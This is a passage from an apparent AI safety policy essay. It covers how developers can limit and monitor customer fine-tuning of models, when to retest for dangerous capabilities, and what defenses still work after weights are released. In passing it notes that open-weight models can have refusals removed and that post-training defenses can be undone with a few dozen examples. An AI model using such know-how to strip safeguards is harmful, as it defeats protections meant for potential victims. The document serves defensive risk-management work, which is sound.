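Limits on access prevent most attackers from training the model. A developer can refuse to sell RFT, sell it only to approved customers, or release a model in stages. Staged release is particularly useful because the developer can keep the model closed at first, measure how much early customers improve it, and use the results to decide whether to publish the weights. But early customers may not include anyone as determined as a real attacker.

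Monitoring makes a smaller margin acceptable, because the provider can stop a dangerous project before the customer uses the result. This works only if the provider tests for the relevant ability and acts on what it finds. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could happen faster than a developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market.

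### When to test again

The simplest rule is to repeat the tests on a schedule. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The policy used calendar time because the company had no good way to measure the improvements. A schedule is easy to follow, but a major new method could appear the day after a test.

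The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for companies to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power or user access, for example. New training methods and lower prices aren't among its examples, but companies can add them. In its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind says only that it "may" test more often or use a different alert threshold if progress makes its buffer inadequate.

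A developer could instead tie new tests to the conditions an attacker must meet.

| Condition | Event that should prompt a new test |
|---|---|
| Access to training | A service starts selling RFT on the model, or someone steals the weights |
| A working grader | Someone publishes scored tasks close to the dangerous one |
| Some initial success | The model succeeds at a task it had always failed |
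| Enough tasks and money | A useful run becomes affordable for an attacker the developer had ruled out |

The developer should also test again when an outside group gets a larger gain than its own evaluators did, since this contradicts its estimate of $g$. A fall in price is the easiest trigger to define. If the developer assumed a budget of $1,000 and its own successful run cost $5,000, it would need to reconsider once the price had fallen by 80 percent.

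### What still works once the weights are public

Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer limit access or monitor training jobs, because anyone can train a copy on their own machines. New tests can still warn governments and potential victims, but the developer can't withdraw the model in response. In its post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that releasing a safer replacement can help make the old one obsolete. A safety margin still works, but the developer has to make it large enough before release because the margin can't be increased later.

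Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data can also help after release, because it makes initial success less likely. The UK AI Security Institute says its joint study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defenses added after training. People can undo current versions of those defenses in minutes with a few dozen examples. Filtering is better suited to biology, where a grader can't easily supply the missing knowledge, than to hacking. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as the skills that attackers and defenders share in cybersecurity.

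### Will the next general model overtake the specialist?

A developer might reply that customers' training hardly matters because the next general model will soon be better than any specialist model customers can produce. Some evidence supports this. Davidson and colleagues note that improvements made after training are often narrow, while more computing power in the original training tends to improve many abilities, usually including those the narrow methods target. General models have also caught up with specialists on some of the practical tasks described earlier.

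The reply holds only if the attacker can use the new model for the dangerous task. A closed model may be more capable but refuse to help, while a specialist based on an open-weight model runs on the attacker's own computer with its refusals removed. Customers can also train each new model, so specialists may regain their lead with every generation. The reply is much stronger if the new model has already had so much similar training that RFT adds little.

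Even then, the argument shows only that releasing the original model may add little to a danger that other models will soon create anyway, not that the model is unable to cause harm. Anthropic's current policy calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

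If a customer's training produces a dangerous ability six months before a general model would have it, defenders lose six months of preparation time. In cybersecurity, they could have used that time to find and fix the flaws that the customer's model can now exploit. The loss matters less if defenders already have access to a model that is at least as good and have had time to use it.
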